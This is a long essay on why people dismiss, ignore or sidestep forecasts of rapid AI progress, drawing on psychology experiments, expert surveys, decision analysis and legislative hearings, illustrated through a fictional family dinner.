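Tom could also be relying on the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely or common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Quist's *Why Do We Ignore Existential Risks?* summarises the journalist Bryan Walsh's argument that people ignore threats such as asteroids because nobody alive has experienced one. No one at Maria's dinner has lived through the arrival of AGI or the first industrial revolution either.

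A lack of examples is sometimes good evidence. A claim that lifts often fall is less believable if nobody in your family has heard of one falling. But a lack of examples is much weaker evidence against an event that could happen only once. Geologists can use traces of earlier asteroid impacts to estimate how often they occur, which nobody can do for AGI.

The heuristic could push people in either direction. Tom doubts Maria because he remembers that self-driving cars arrived late. Another listener might think of *The Terminator* and find an AI catastrophe too easy to imagine. People who use AI more at work rate their risk of losing their job higher, perhaps because each impressive answer gives them another example to remember. They might also be learning something true about their jobs. Almost any reaction can fit some remembered example, so a researcher testing this explanation would have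 to find out which examples people had in mind before they gave their opinion.

Trippenbach and colleagues note that few people searched for "AI regulation" until late August 2025, when newspapers reported suicides involving AI, even though prominent warnings of extinction had appeared for years. They take this as a sign that vivid, present harms engage people more. But people look up whatever is in the news, and a search doesn't show that anyone changed their estimate of a risk.

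### Smoke in the waiting room

In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to complete a questionnaire in a room that gradually filled with smoke. Of the students who were alone, 75 percent reported the smoke. When three students sat together, somebody reported it in only three of eight groups, or 38 percent. Of the students who sat with two actors who ignored the smoke, only 10 percent reported it.

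Company should have made a report more likely. If each of three students had acted independently, with the same 75 percent chance as a student alone, at least one of them would have reported the smoke in 98 percent of groups:

1 − 0.25³ ≈ 0.98

Eight groups is a small number, but five silent groups out of eight would be almost impossible if the true rate were 98 percent.

Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on the dangers of AI, mentions two reasons why people in a group may fail to act in his essay *Bystander Apathy*. One is diffusion of responsibility, in which everyone hopes that somebody else will act. The other is pluralistic ignorance, in which each person feels uneasy but tries to look calm while checking the others' faces. Because they all do this, everyone sees calm people and concludes that nobody else is worried.

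People are not always so passive. Skeptoid, a podcast about popular myths, quotes a study of video recordings of real public conflicts, in which one or more bystanders intervened about 90 percent of the time. Intervention was most likely when the most people were present. This contradicts the smoke experiment less than it may seem to. In a crowd of ten, each person needs only a 21 percent chance of stepping in to make it 90 percent likely that somebody does. A fight is also easy to recognise, while smoke from a vent, like a forecast about AI, might be nothing.

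### Why Yudkowsky thinks nobody will sound the alarm

Yudkowsky, in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, uses the smoke experiment to explain what a fire alarm is for. Smoke coming under a door is better evidence of a fire than an alarm bell, which usually turns out to be a drill or a fault. Yet people who hesitate at the smoke will get up when they hear the bell. Yudkowsky argues that this is because the bell creates common knowledge. Everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so they can leave without looking foolish.

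Yudkowsky argues that AGI will have no such alarm. Some researchers said it was too early to work on making advanced AI safe and that they would start when AGI was closer. He replies that they have not said how they would know it was close. He borrows a comparison from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. If astronomers saw an alien spaceship that would land in thirty years, people would immediately start thinking about how to prepare, and anyone who wanted to wait ought to have a schedule for when to begin.

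Yudkowsky also argues that important inventions have often seemed decades away, even to scientists, five years before they arrived. One reader illustrated this with a twenty-sided die. Someone rolling it until a 1 comes up should always expect to need 20 more rolls, even after 50 failures or just before the roll that succeeds. A forecaster whose estimate stays at twenty years until the invention arrives may therefore have done nothing wrong. But AI researchers can see partial progress and update their estimates, which someone rolling a die can't do.

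In an online discussion of *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), a reader objected that AI had supposedly been ten years away for longer than the reader had been alive. Some inventions arrive sooner than experts expect and others take longer. Yudkowsky's examples don't show which is more common, since an invention that surprised its experts makes a better story than one they are still waiting for.

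His prediction about the missing signal has done better. According to *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?*, people proposed chess, Go, art and driving, among other things, as signs that AGI was imminent, and AI then managed each of them without general agreement that AGI was near. People may have ignored the alarm, or these may have been poor tests of general ability, as many sceptics would say. It would help to know what those sceptics said about the tests before AI passed them. One reader suggested asking AI researchers to name their personal fire alarm and say how much warning it would give.

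Yudkowsky may be too sure that people in the smoky room hesitate mainly because they worry about how they will look, and that doubt about the fire has little to do with it. The students who stayed in their seats told Latané and Darley they had decided it wasn't a fire, and many said it was steam or vapour from the air conditioning. They may have been making excuses, but if they meant it, the others' calm had changed what they believed as well as what they did.

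Training could also partly explain why people leave a building when a fire alarm rings. Another reader pointed out that they have practised doing so since childhood. Nobody has practised responding to AGI, so people might not act even on a signal that everyone recognised.

It sometimes makes sense to be reassured by calm people. But in the smoky room nobody knew more than anyone else, so each student could learn almost nothing from three calm faces. Tom has some reason to stay calm because Narayanan and Kapoor, who have studied AI closely, expect slow change, but he has very little reason to be reassured by relatives who have never looked into the question.

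### The laughter at the White House

At a White House briefing in March 2023, the Fox News reporter Peter Doocy told the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, that an expert, Yudkowsky, had warned that everyone on Earth would die without an indefinite pause in AI development. Doocy asked whether she agreed that this did not sound good, and people laughed.

This looks a lot like the smoky room. Any reporter who took the warning seriously might have kept quiet after hearing the others laugh. Witte's theory could explain the laughter as relief from fear of something that nobody in the room could prevent. But Doocy's understatement was also funny, and people can laugh at a line without having an opinion about its subject. Or most of the reporters may have thought the claim was ridiculous. Exponential growth bias doesn't explain much here, because Doocy's question gave them no trend to misjudge.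 Somebody would have had to ask the reporters in private what they believed, and what they thought their colleagues believed, to find out whether this was pluralistic ignorance.

Two months later, the Center for AI Safety published a short statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. This was about as close to a fire alarm as a public statement could be, and it made the subject more respectable. If many people had been hiding their worry to avoid looking foolish, some should then have spoken up. But Trippenbach and colleagues find little strong evidence that the statement, or other warnings of the time, increased public interest in regulating AI. They rely partly on internet searches, which are a poor measure of what people say to their friends. Tom also couldn't learn what his own family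 thinks from a statement signed by strangers.

### Which explanation fits which person?

The three mechanisms make different predictions about the same forecast.

| | Fear without efficacy | Exponential growth bias | Other people's calm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who should dismiss the forecast | People who see a serious threat and nothing they can do | People who extend recent progress in a straight line | People surrounded by others who seem unconcerned |
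| What should make them take it more seriously | An action they believe would help | Working through the doublings one at a time | Learning that others are privately worried |
| If the news were good | They have no fear to control | They underestimate it just as much | They ignore it if others do |
| Best evidence | Strong warnings with low efficacy produced the most defensive responses | People greatly underestimated growing series in experiments | Reports of smoke fell from 75 percent alone to 10 percent beside calm actors |
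| Main difficulty with AI | Many people see little threat, and frightening messages rarely backfire | The trend may end, and people often hear a date instead of a trend | Some calm people have good reasons |

Fear explains Ana's response better than Tom's. She already takes the threat seriously and has no idea what to do about it, and Witte expects people in that position to respond with avoidance. Witte's model can explain denial only in people who already take the threat seriously, so it works badly for those who have never thought AI was much of a threat. The experiments also give little support to the idea that frightening messages usually drive people away.

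Exponential growth bias better explains the view of someone who follows AI, sees this year's improvement and expects about the same again next year. It doesn't require a wish or fear, and people in experiments make large errors. It can't fully explain the view of anyone who has thought about the trend and expects it to end.

Other people's calm is a good candidate for explaining Tom's first reaction, because it made a very large difference in the smoke experiment and could affect nearly everyone, including people who have never seen a graph of AI progress. But nobody has shown that it works the same way for a forecast. People who see smoke have to decide what to do within minutes, while Tom has time to go home and look things up.

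To find out why Tom laughed, Maria could raise the subject again when they are alone. If he admits that he has wondered about it too, he was probably laughing for the family's benefit. If he still thinks three years is absurd, she could ask how long a task AI will manage in two years if it manages one-hour tasks now and that length doubles every four months. He might say seven hours, because he added an hour every four months instead of doubling, or he might say 64 and explain why he doesn't believe the doubling will last.

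## Why do people agree and then carry on as before?

Ana thinks Maria is probably right, but she still starts her accounting course on Monday. In 2026 a blogger described many people like her, including journalists, designers, musicians, teachers and military officers. The blogger had shown them what the latest AI tools could do and how far they had come in two years. Most people were nodding within five minutes, and many began to work out what it meant for their own jobs. After the conversation they went back to normal, except for perhaps 1 or 2 percent who made a big change in their lives. The blogger compares the rest to the people of Clock Town in the video game *Majora's Mask*, who can see the moon falling towards them but go on preparing for a festival.

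This is one person's impression, and the percentage is a guess. Some listeners may have nodded because a friend was keen on the subject. The blogger would have noticed someone quitting a job, but probably not someone moving their savings or choosing a different course. The comparison is also a little unfair, because the moon in the game will crash in three days unless somebody stops it, and AGI has no fixed date.

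*Reflections on AI Timelines* (2026), an essay by a college student, describes something similar on campus. Many of the student's friends want to be lawyers, which will take another five or six years, and nobody mentions automation when they plan their careers. The student concludes that these friends have no idea what is coming, but doesn't report asking them. The student thinks AGI could be less than two years away and is still at college too, so staying in college doesn't show whether someone has thought about it.

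### Accepting a fact and ignoring what follows from it

In *States of Denial* (2001), a book about how people respond to atrocities, the sociologist Stanley Cohen distinguished three kinds of denial. In literal denial, people say the killings never happened. In interpretive denial, they admit that something happened but call it something else, such as a security operation. In implicatory denial, they accept that the killings happened, but not that they need to feel or do anything about them.

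Tom's laughter would be literal denial. A colleague who agreed that AI will do nearly all office work, but called it a better kind of spreadsheet, would be showing interpretive denial. Ana's response looks like implicatory denial.

These labels fit a documented massacre better than a forecast. If Maria is wrong, Tom isn't denying anything, and if AI changes society as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, "normal technology" is a good description of it. Ana, however, can ignore the consequences of her belief whether or not it is true. But anyone who accuses her of this has to say what her belief requires her to do.

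In *Living in Denial* (2011), the sociologist Kari Norgaard describes implicatory denial in a Norwegian community she calls Bygdaby during the unusually warm winter of 2000–2001. The first snow came two months late, ice fishing was impossible, and newspapers blamed global warming. Yet residents did not write letters to the editor, pressure politicians or use less fossil fuel. According to *Living in Denial in Norway*, Skeptical Science's review of the book, the community had about 14,000 people and had largely escaped the campaigns that spread doubt about climate change in the United States. Misinformation is therefore unlikely to explain the residents' inaction.

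Ignorance was also an unlikely explanation, because the residents in Norgaard's *Climate Change in the Age of Numbing* seem informed and concerned, but uncomfortable with the subject. "We live in one way, and we think in another," one of them said. Norgaard calls this socially organised denial, meaning that a community's shared habits keep a troubling fact out of everyday life. Nobody has to lie or suppress a thought alone, because the subject rarely comes up at work or in the shops. Maria's family could do the same by never mentioning her forecast again.

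Norgaard studied one community, Bygdaby, through one winter and had no comparison town where people talked more, so we can't tell whether the silence prevented action or people stopped talking because they saw nothing to do. Residents also had little to gain individually, since the climate would hardly have changed even if all 14,000 had given up driving. The ski industry, which could protect its own income, did respond to the warm winter by spending a lot on artificial snow.

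Ana's decision about which course to take is more like the ski industry's problem than the drivers'. If Maria is right, Ana herself will benefit from better training, provided she can find it. Whether she can is again a problem of efficacy.

### Knowing something without feeling it

Visitors to the Skywalk, a glass walkway over the Grand Canyon, wouldn't step onto it unless they believed it would hold them, yet some of them tremble. *Alief and Belief* (Gendler, 2008) explains such reactions with a mental state it calls "alief", an automatic response that combines an image, a feeling and an urge to act. A person's surroundings can trigger an alief whatever the person believes. On the Skywalk, the view triggers the thought of a long drop, fear and an urge to step back.

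Ana may have the opposite problem. She believes that her working life could soon change completely, but nothing at the college looks alarming, and the enrolment form, the fee and the other students all trigger her usual response to starting a course.

Some philosophers doubt that alief exists as a separate state and think that more familiar states, such as belief and imagination, can explain the same behaviour. Schwitzgebel (2017) argues in *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief* that fully believing a statement requires living by it as well as sincerely agreeing with it. On his view, Ana only partly believes Maria, whereas Gendler's view allows that she believes Maria completely and still responds as if nothing will change.

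Neither view shows that Ana is making a mistake. Schwitzgebel's standard is also hard to apply to a probability. Someone who thinks Maria's forecast has a one-in-five chance of being right might be living by that belief when they take the accounting course.

In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith recalls that when he first heard about the dangers of AI in 2013, he laughed and asked whether it was like the film *I, Robot*. He later took the argument seriously and worked on the subject, but it didn't feel real. When he thought about nuclear war he pictured charred cities, but when he thought about AI he could only come up with "nano-bots". He asked someone at the office how to imagine AI killing them, and the answer was "whirling knives". Many people he met in the field were also convinced by the argument but didn't feel that the danger was real.

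At first Carlsmith thought his calm might be evidence that the argument was wrong. He still thinks a gut feeling can be a useful warning, but he now trusts his own less about AI. "Realization is an art distinct from belief," he writes. A recruit can know that some of his friends will die and still be unprepared when it happens. People know they will die, but a diagnosis can make them feel it for the first time.

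Carlsmith also had gut reactions to things he had already predicted. He expected language models to improve quickly, but the new models of 2023 still startled him. A friend remarked that intelligent agents would soon be living in simulations, and Carlsmith agreed. Months later, researchers put 25 artificial agents in a small simulated town. When he saw a picture of the town, he suddenly felt it was more likely that he was living in a simulation himself, even though he had learned almost nothing he hadn't already expected.

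Carlsmith was writing about existential risk and relied on introspection, but the same thing could happen with a short timeline. Someone who says AI will soon do office work may still be shocked when it does their own job.

### Checking today's estimate against tomorrow's

Carlsmith uses probability theory to check for this mistake in advance. A person's estimate today should equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely they think each one is. So nobody should think there is more than a 50 percent chance that their estimate will double, or more than a 10 percent chance that it will rise tenfold.

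Suppose Tom gives Maria's forecast a 5 percent chance. She asks what he would say if AI did all of his office's accounts for a month without help, and he admits that he would go up to 50 percent. That is a tenfold rise, so he should think there is at most a 10 percent chance of seeing it:

0.10 × 50% = 5%

If he thinks there is a 30 percent chance of seeing it, his estimate today should be at least 15 percent, even if he would lower that estimate to zero otherwise.

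Carlsmith caught himself making this mistake. He had published a 5 percent estimate for a catastrophe from AI by 2070 and a 65 percent estimate that sufficiently advanced systems would exist by then. Dividing 5 by 65 gives about an 8 percent chance of catastrophe if such systems exist. He was predicting that, faced with machines that outstripped people in science and strategy, he would be 92 percent confident of avoiding one. He expected to be much more frightened than that, so he decided that 5 percent was too low.

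The calculation shows that two answers conflict, but not which one is wrong. Tom could decide that he had overestimated how much the accounts would impress him. Carlsmith also allows that people should not always adopt now the fear they expect to feel later. Someone with a phobia of flying knows that a crash will feel more likely once the plane takes off, but shouldn't raise their estimate of the risk now.

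One reader of Carlsmith's essay asked who had acted differently after changing their estimates, and whether it had helped. Even if Ana's feelings fully matched her beliefs, she might still not know which course to take.

### When experts don't connect their answers

AI researchers, too, sometimes give inconsistent answers. In the newest AI Impacts survey, their dates for when AI could do every task and when it could do every occupation were 56 years apart.

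The definitions make this gap surprising. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports the first survey, says that high-level machine intelligence exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which reports the 2023 survey, defines an occupation as fully automatable when unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than human workers, and full automation of labour as the point when this is true of all occupations. The survey told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption" and to ignore any advantage of simply being human, such as being accepted on a jury.

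Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task can also do every occupation. The predicted date for occupations should therefore be no later than the one for tasks, but in all four surveys it was decades later.

| Survey | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
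| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) put the two questions to different participants, so the different answers don't mean that individual researchers contradicted themselves. If the two groups were otherwise similar, the wording changed the answers, which suggests that many researchers had no settled view from which to derive both dates.

Some respondents may have considered adoption despite the instruction not to. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, mistakenly says that full automation of labour, as the survey defines it, also requires economic deployment. Busy respondents could have misread the question in the same way.

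The order of the questions may also matter. Respondents gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers before they gave one for all occupations. Someone who has just pictured surgery may become more cautious. The phrase "all occupations" also prompts people to look for the hardest job to automate, while "every task" may sound like a general description of a very capable machine.

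Part of the gap may come from how researchers calculate the dates. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that respondents give a few pairs of years and probabilities, and researchers then fit a curve to each person's answers and combine the curves. Both steps involve judgement, so a date such as 2164 is less precise than it looks. But the gap has appeared in every survey, and in 2023 even the dates for a 10 percent chance were ten years apart, at 2027 and 2037.

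The gap may exist because "every task" stays abstract until somebody mentions a specific job, such as surgeon. If so, Ana might agree that AI will outdo people at nearly everything without ever asking herself whether that includes accountants.

Experts' priorities can also seem inconsistent with their worries. In the 2024 survey, according to Portfolio, 51 percent of researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. But 34 percent wanted AI to develop faster over the next five years, the same share that wanted it to slow down. In a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3 percent named existential risk as their main concern.

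The two studies had different samples, and the researchers who wanted faster progress may have been the ones who saw little danger. Someone can also give a disaster a 10 percent chance and spend most days worrying about something else. In the AI Impacts survey, 72 percent supported more research on AI safety, but a person can support that whether they want AI progress to be faster or slower.

According to Futurism's *Economists Starting to Admit They May Have Been Wrong About AI*, 69 economists gave a 14 percent chance to "rapid" progress by 2030, meaning AI that could do years of research in days and act as independently as a chief executive. In that case, they expected 59.3 percent of US adults to be in the labour force, compared with 61.9 percent now. This fall seems small if AI can do a chief executive's job, though it would take the rate below 60 percent for the first time in more than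 five decades. Companies would also have had little time to adopt the technology, and the economists may have thought this through and concluded that adoption would be slow.

People do connect some of their beliefs about AI. NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery* describes an August 2026 survey of 10,980 US adults and an internal poll of 1,334 Anthropic employees. US workers expected AI to be able to do 28 percent of their work by 2030, and Anthropic's staff expected 75 percent. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment. These results are evidence against the idea that people never think about the consequences, although Anthropic published them and has an interest in the subject.

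### When it makes sense to stay on the course

Whether carrying on is a mistake depends on the alternatives. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an accounting degree is worth 100 to a student if the world stays roughly normal and nothing if AI transforms it. A more flexible path, perhaps a shorter course combined with paid work, is worth 60 in the first case and 40 in the second.

If *p* is the probability of transformation, the average value of each path is:

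degree = 100 × (1 − *p*)

flexible path = 60 × (1 − *p*) + 40 × *p*

The two are equal when *p* is 50 percent. Below that, the student should keep the degree, even though it would be worthless in a transformed world.

Now suppose there is also a precaution that costs 2 and saves 30 if the transformation comes, for example choosing a college that lets students leave after two years with a certificate and no further fees. This pays off on average when 30 × *p* is more than 2, or when *p* is above about 7 percent.

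| Chance of transformation | Degree | Flexible path | Average gain from the precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95 | 59 | −0.5 |
| 20% | 80 | 56 | 4 |
| 50% | 50 | 50 | 13 |
| 60% | 40 | 48 | 16 |

Ben, who sits next to Ana on the first day, thinks there is a 20 percent chance that Maria is right. He should stay on the course and take the precaution. If he does nothing, his only mistake is skipping the precaution.

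Ben could also overreact. Dropping out for the flexible path would leave him 24 worse off on average, six times the loss from skipping the precaution. *Enough about AI timelines*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes people who abandon projects that might not have their greatest effect until 2029, then spend months looking for something faster and end up with something worse. They seem to assume that work counts only if they finish it before the forecast date.

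Ana thinks Maria is probably right. If "probably" means 60 percent, the flexible path is better for her by 8. But this assumes her choice on Monday is final. Suppose she can start the degree and leave if the transformation becomes obvious, though leaving late gives her 30 instead of 40. At 60 percent, starting the degree is then worth 58 on average, and the flexible path 48. Taking the flexible path immediately would make sense only if she were more than 80 percent sure that Maria is right.

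That plan works only if she recognises the moment to leave. Yudkowsky thinks there will be no clear signal, and Carlsmith's experience suggests she might expect the evidence and still not act until it feels real. She would do better to write down now what would make her leave, such as accounting firms in her city no longer taking on trainees.

Her decision also depends on how much the flexible path would help in a transformed world. If it would be worth only 10 there, switching at once is better only if the probability of such a world is above 80 percent, even if she could never leave the degree. If AI would make both paths worthless, or make everyone equally rich, the degree is better at any probability below 100 percent, because her choice matters only if the world stays normal. So a person can expect enormous changes and still have no reason to choose a different career.

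Some precautions mainly help other people. Writing to a politician takes Ana an hour, and even if her letter improves AI policy, she will receive only a tiny share of the benefit. Like the drivers in Bygdaby, she may reasonably decide that it isn't worth doing for her own sake, although everyone would be better off if enough people wrote. The letter would seem worthwhile only if she cared about other people or expected many of them to write too.

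The blogger who compared people to the inhabitants of Clock Town counted those who had made a big change in their lives. On these numbers, most people who think a transformation is possible but unlikely shouldn't make such a change, so asking them about small precautions would reveal more. If Ana has looked for a course she can leave early and decided what would make her leave, she has thought about what Maria said. If she has done neither, she may be ignoring the implications, or she may not know which precautions would be useful, in which case she might ask Maria.

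## Why do follow-up questions move to side issues?

When Maria's father heard that AI might do nearly all office work within three years, he asked about water. A better-documented case comes from a US Senate hearing on 16 May 2023. The chair, Senator Richard Blumenthal, reminded Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that Altman had called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Blumenthal then added, "You may have had in mind the effect on jobs," which he called his own biggest nightmare.

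In the official transcript, the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-037*, Blumenthal had already turned to jobs, a subject from his opening remarks, before he brought up the quotation. He then asked Altman what his biggest nightmare was, which gave Altman an easy chance to correct him. This makes it less certain that Blumenthal heard a warning about extinction and could think only of unemployment, although it sounds that way.

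Altman talked about jobs. He said that GPT-4 would automate some of them entirely, that the new jobs would be better, and that people should think of GPT-4 as "a tool, not a creature". Christina Montgomery, an IBM executive, also answered about jobs. The third witness, Professor Gary Marcus, said he didn't think employment was Altman's worst fear. "And he never told us what his worst fear actually is," Marcus added. When Blumenthal let him reply, Altman said he feared that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world". He said this could happen in many ways but didn't mention extinction. Blumenthal then called on Senator Josh Hawley, who asked about elections.

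The man who knew what the quotation meant had two chances to explain it and was vague both times. He may have been protecting his company, or he may have thought the senator wanted to hear about jobs. The senators didn't press him, but they were still interested in the larger danger. When the same subcommittee met again in July, the witnesses were Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Dario Amodei (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*).

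### What Canadian legislators asked

A Canadian parliamentary hearing gives a small sample of how often follow-up questions move to side issues. On 26 November 2025, Malo Bourgon told a committee that the race to superintelligence would by default end in a loss of human control and probably in extinction. Bourgon runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. The other witness, Antoine Guilmain, a privacy lawyer, advised against hasty legislation. Members then questioned the two for about an hour.

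The table sorts every question that members asked Bourgon, alone or together with Guilmain, in the Canadian House of Commons' *Evidence* (2025). Each exchange counts once. If a member asked several questions in one turn, the exchange is grouped by the first one. Luc Thériault has his own column because he asked almost half of the questions.

| What the question was about | Thériault | Other members | Total | Example |
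|---|---|---|---|---|
| The claim itself | 3 | 1 | 4 | Are the people who give these warnings alarmists? |
| Its consequences | 1 | 0 | 1 | What about AI that acts without human control? |
| Possible responses | 2 | 5 | 7 | Are voluntary codes enough, or should there be a moratorium? |
| Other matters | 0 | 2 | 2 | Should Parliament use AI? |

Twelve of the 14 questions were about Bourgon's claim, its consequences or what to do about it. Nobody asked him about AI's water use or whether machines have feelings. The remaining two questions, listed under "other matters", were about how Parliament and other governments use AI, which is a reasonable thing for a legislator to ask.

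Some of the questions could be sorted differently. The one about uncontrolled AI could count as a question about the claim, because Thériault asked whether recent tests supported it. Another member, Church, asked about product liability, and Bourgon replied that liability would be useful but wouldn't solve the problem he was most worried about. Church's question could move to "other matters", which would then have three questions.

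The count also leaves out questions put only to Guilmain. One member, Cooper, spent his whole turn asking him about the European Union's AI Act, what it would cost businesses, and whether Canada could learn from the more flexible British approach. Cooper may simply have cared about the burden on businesses, but a member who found talk of extinction silly or upsetting could ask the same questions and not appear in the table.

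Thériault had proposed the committee's study of AI after reading a warning about extinction that he said "blew me away". Excluding his questions, only one out of eight was about the claim itself. He persisted at the next meeting, asking the witnesses to answer people who call such talk alarmist, according to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #20 for Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics*.

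One hearing is weak evidence. Two of the 14 questions were on other matters, which would be consistent with a true share of anywhere from about 2 to 43 percent if the questions were a random sample of what legislators ask. They weren't a random sample, since members heard one another's questions and one member asked six, so the real uncertainty is larger.

### An easier question in place of a hard one

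The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick used the term "attribute substitution" for the common mistake of answering an easier question in place of a hard one without noticing. In a 1988 study, researchers asked students how happy they were with their lives and how often they went on dates. The two answers were almost unrelated when the happiness question came first, but closely related when the dating question did. Having just thought about their love lives, many students apparently used them to judge their lives as a whole.

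Blumenthal might have done something similar. It is hard to say what another person meant by a threat to humanity's existence, and much easier to say what worries you about AI. He named jobs as his own nightmare in the same sentence. But he might also have been using the quotation to introduce a subject he had already planned to raise.

Altman's answer fits the theory badly. Substitution happens without the person noticing, and Altman presumably remembered what he had meant.

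Applying the theory to Maria's father also takes an extra step, because he asked a question rather than answering one. He would first have had to ask himself something hard, such as what would happen to his children if Maria were right, then replace it with something easier, such as whether AI is good or bad, and finally ask about something bad he had read about. That is possible, but nobody could tell from his words. Maria could ask him to repeat her forecast before she answers. If he says "You think AI is going to be a big problem", he has probably replaced her claim with a simpler one. If he repeats it correctly and still wants to talk about water, his question needs a different explanation.

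### A better chatbot, or something that runs companies

Two people can also use the same words but picture different machines. In *Artificial General Intelligence*, a short Q&A for a broad audience, AGI safety researcher Steven Byrnes contrasts picturing future AI as a better ChatGPT with picturing it as the arrival of a new intelligent species. He asks readers to imagine giving an AI some money and telling it to found a company, which it does as well as the most capable human chief executive working remotely. There could be millions of copies, each costing ten cents an hour, or $876 a year if it worked around the clock.

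Someone with the first picture will naturally ask whether the chatbot will stop making things up, whether pupils will cheat with it and how much water it uses. These are sensible questions about a better chatbot. Someone with the second picture is more likely to ask who would own the companies and what would be left for people to do.

Members in Ottawa heard both descriptions of AI. Guilmain compared today's AI to a really bad summer student, while Bourgon talked about machines that could do all cognitive work and automate automation. A member who had the summer student in mind could listen carefully to Bourgon and still ask how to supervise today's AI. In Washington, Altman himself gave senators the first description when he told them to think of GPT-4 as a tool.

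Byrnes guesses, but hasn't tested, that a random person who has used ChatGPT would describe a future much like today, except that chatbots make fewer mistakes and write better essays. One reader doubted that the two pictures, AI as a tool and AI as a new species, are really different. The reader argued that a language model given a longer memory, better reasoning and a robot body will at some point look like a new species, with no clear moment at which the tool became an agent. Byrnes answered that he isn't writing for people who already think this way.

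The reader's objection is a good one about the technology, but it barely weakens Byrnes's point about conversations. Even if one kind of AI develops gradually into the other, two people who picture different kinds will still ask different questions. Byrnes also makes no claim about how soon his company-founding AI will exist, so a listener could picture it accurately and still conclude that it is fifty years away.

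### Looking for something to do

Some people change the subject because further explanation is no use to them. ControlAI's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* draws on more than 150 meetings that an adviser at the British campaign group held with parliamentarians and their teams between September 2024 and February 2026. One parliamentarian stopped her halfway through an explanation and asked, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" The parliamentarian said it was possible to go home very aware and still not know what to do. According to ControlAI, the adviser now raises possible next steps much earlier, because one lawmaker alone can't steer the technology and the problem can otherwise seem hopeless or irrelevant.

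A person who isn't offered anything to do about a problem may turn to a smaller one they can act on. Maria's father can't do much about the progress of language models, but he can object to a data centre in his town. Focusing on the data centre looks like the avoidance that Witte's theory of fear predicts, but even if he isn't afraid, he could prefer a problem he can influence.

ControlAI's earlier account, *What we learned from briefing 70 lawmakers on the threat*, suggests an even simpler reason, which is that many lawmakers are new to the subject. Parliamentarians were glad of the chance to ask basic questions about AI. Their staff had little time to study it, and few knew much about the debate. An expert may mistake a newcomer's first question for an evasion. ControlAI wants a ban on superintelligence and would naturally remember the meetings in which someone asked how to help, so its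 account is evidence that such questions occur, but not of how common they are.

### Asking what one's job requires

Legislators ask about legislation because it is their job. The Canadian committee was studying the challenges of AI and "how it should be regulated", so it was natural that possible responses came up most often. Bourgon had also asked Canada to take particular steps, such as starting a global conversation, and one member asked where to start it. Church said before her first question that she was interested in consumer protection and competition. Members have five minutes each, so it makes sense for them to ask about subjects they know.

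*Asking Too Much?* (2017) sorted questions from parliamentary question sessions by type and found that government legislators preferred openly friendly ones, while opposition legislators tended to be more aggressive. Legislators with longer careers were also more aggressive, even towards their own leaders. The study shows that a question depends on who is asking and what they want the audience to see, though it examined the type of question, not its subject.

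ControlAI's adviser had expected a parliamentarian's party to make a large difference in her meetings, but her impression was that other things mattered more, such as whether the parliamentarian had a background in computing or a child who worked in technology. Party may have mattered less because the meetings weren't public hearings.

A family dinner has no parties or time limits, but politeness can also move questions to side issues. Maria has just said something alarming, her brother has laughed at her, and her father wants a peaceful evening. Asking about a newspaper article lets him show interest in her work without taking sides. If politeness is the reason, he might ask something quite different when he drives her to the station.

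### When does a question matter?

One simple way to judge a question without guessing anyone's motive is to check whether some answer to it would change what a person expects or decides to do.

Tom, for example, gives Maria's forecast a 5 percent chance. He asks her whether any large company has closed a whole department because AI now does its work. He thinks there is one chance in ten that she can name one. If she can, he will raise his estimate to 14 percent, and if she can't, he will lower it to 4 percent:

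0.10 × 14% + 0.90 × 4% = 5%

His estimate depends on the answer to this question. If he would start learning a new trade at 10 percent, the answer could also change his plans. If he would start only at 20 percent, neither answer would change them by itself, though the answers to several such questions together might. If he had asked whether AI is conscious, he would probably have stayed at 5 percent whatever the answer.

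The test also depends on how likely the important answer is and how much difference it would make. Otherwise even a question about the weather would pass, because the answer could be that a storm has destroyed every data centre. The table applies the test to six common questions.

| Question | Could an answer change when one expects AI to do office work? | What decision could an answer change? |
|---|---|---|
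| Is AI conscious? | Hardly | How people ought to treat AI systems |
| What is intelligence? | Only if the forecast depends on the word | How to write a law or settle a bet |
| What will happen to jobs? | A little, since early losses are evidence | Training, savings and votes |
| How much water do data centres use? | Only if shortages would slow construction | Whether to allow a data centre, and where |
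| Who controls the systems? | Yes, because their owners can speed up or slow down | Whom to regulate and how |
| What should I do differently? | No | Almost any personal decision |

Whether AI is conscious is the follow-up question least relevant to Maria's forecast. A machine could do the accounts without feeling anything, or have rich feelings and do them badly. Someone who believes that real understanding requires consciousness might disagree, but they should be able to name an office task that an unconscious machine will fail at, which they can then discuss with Maria. The question matters a great deal for other reasons if AI systems can suffer.

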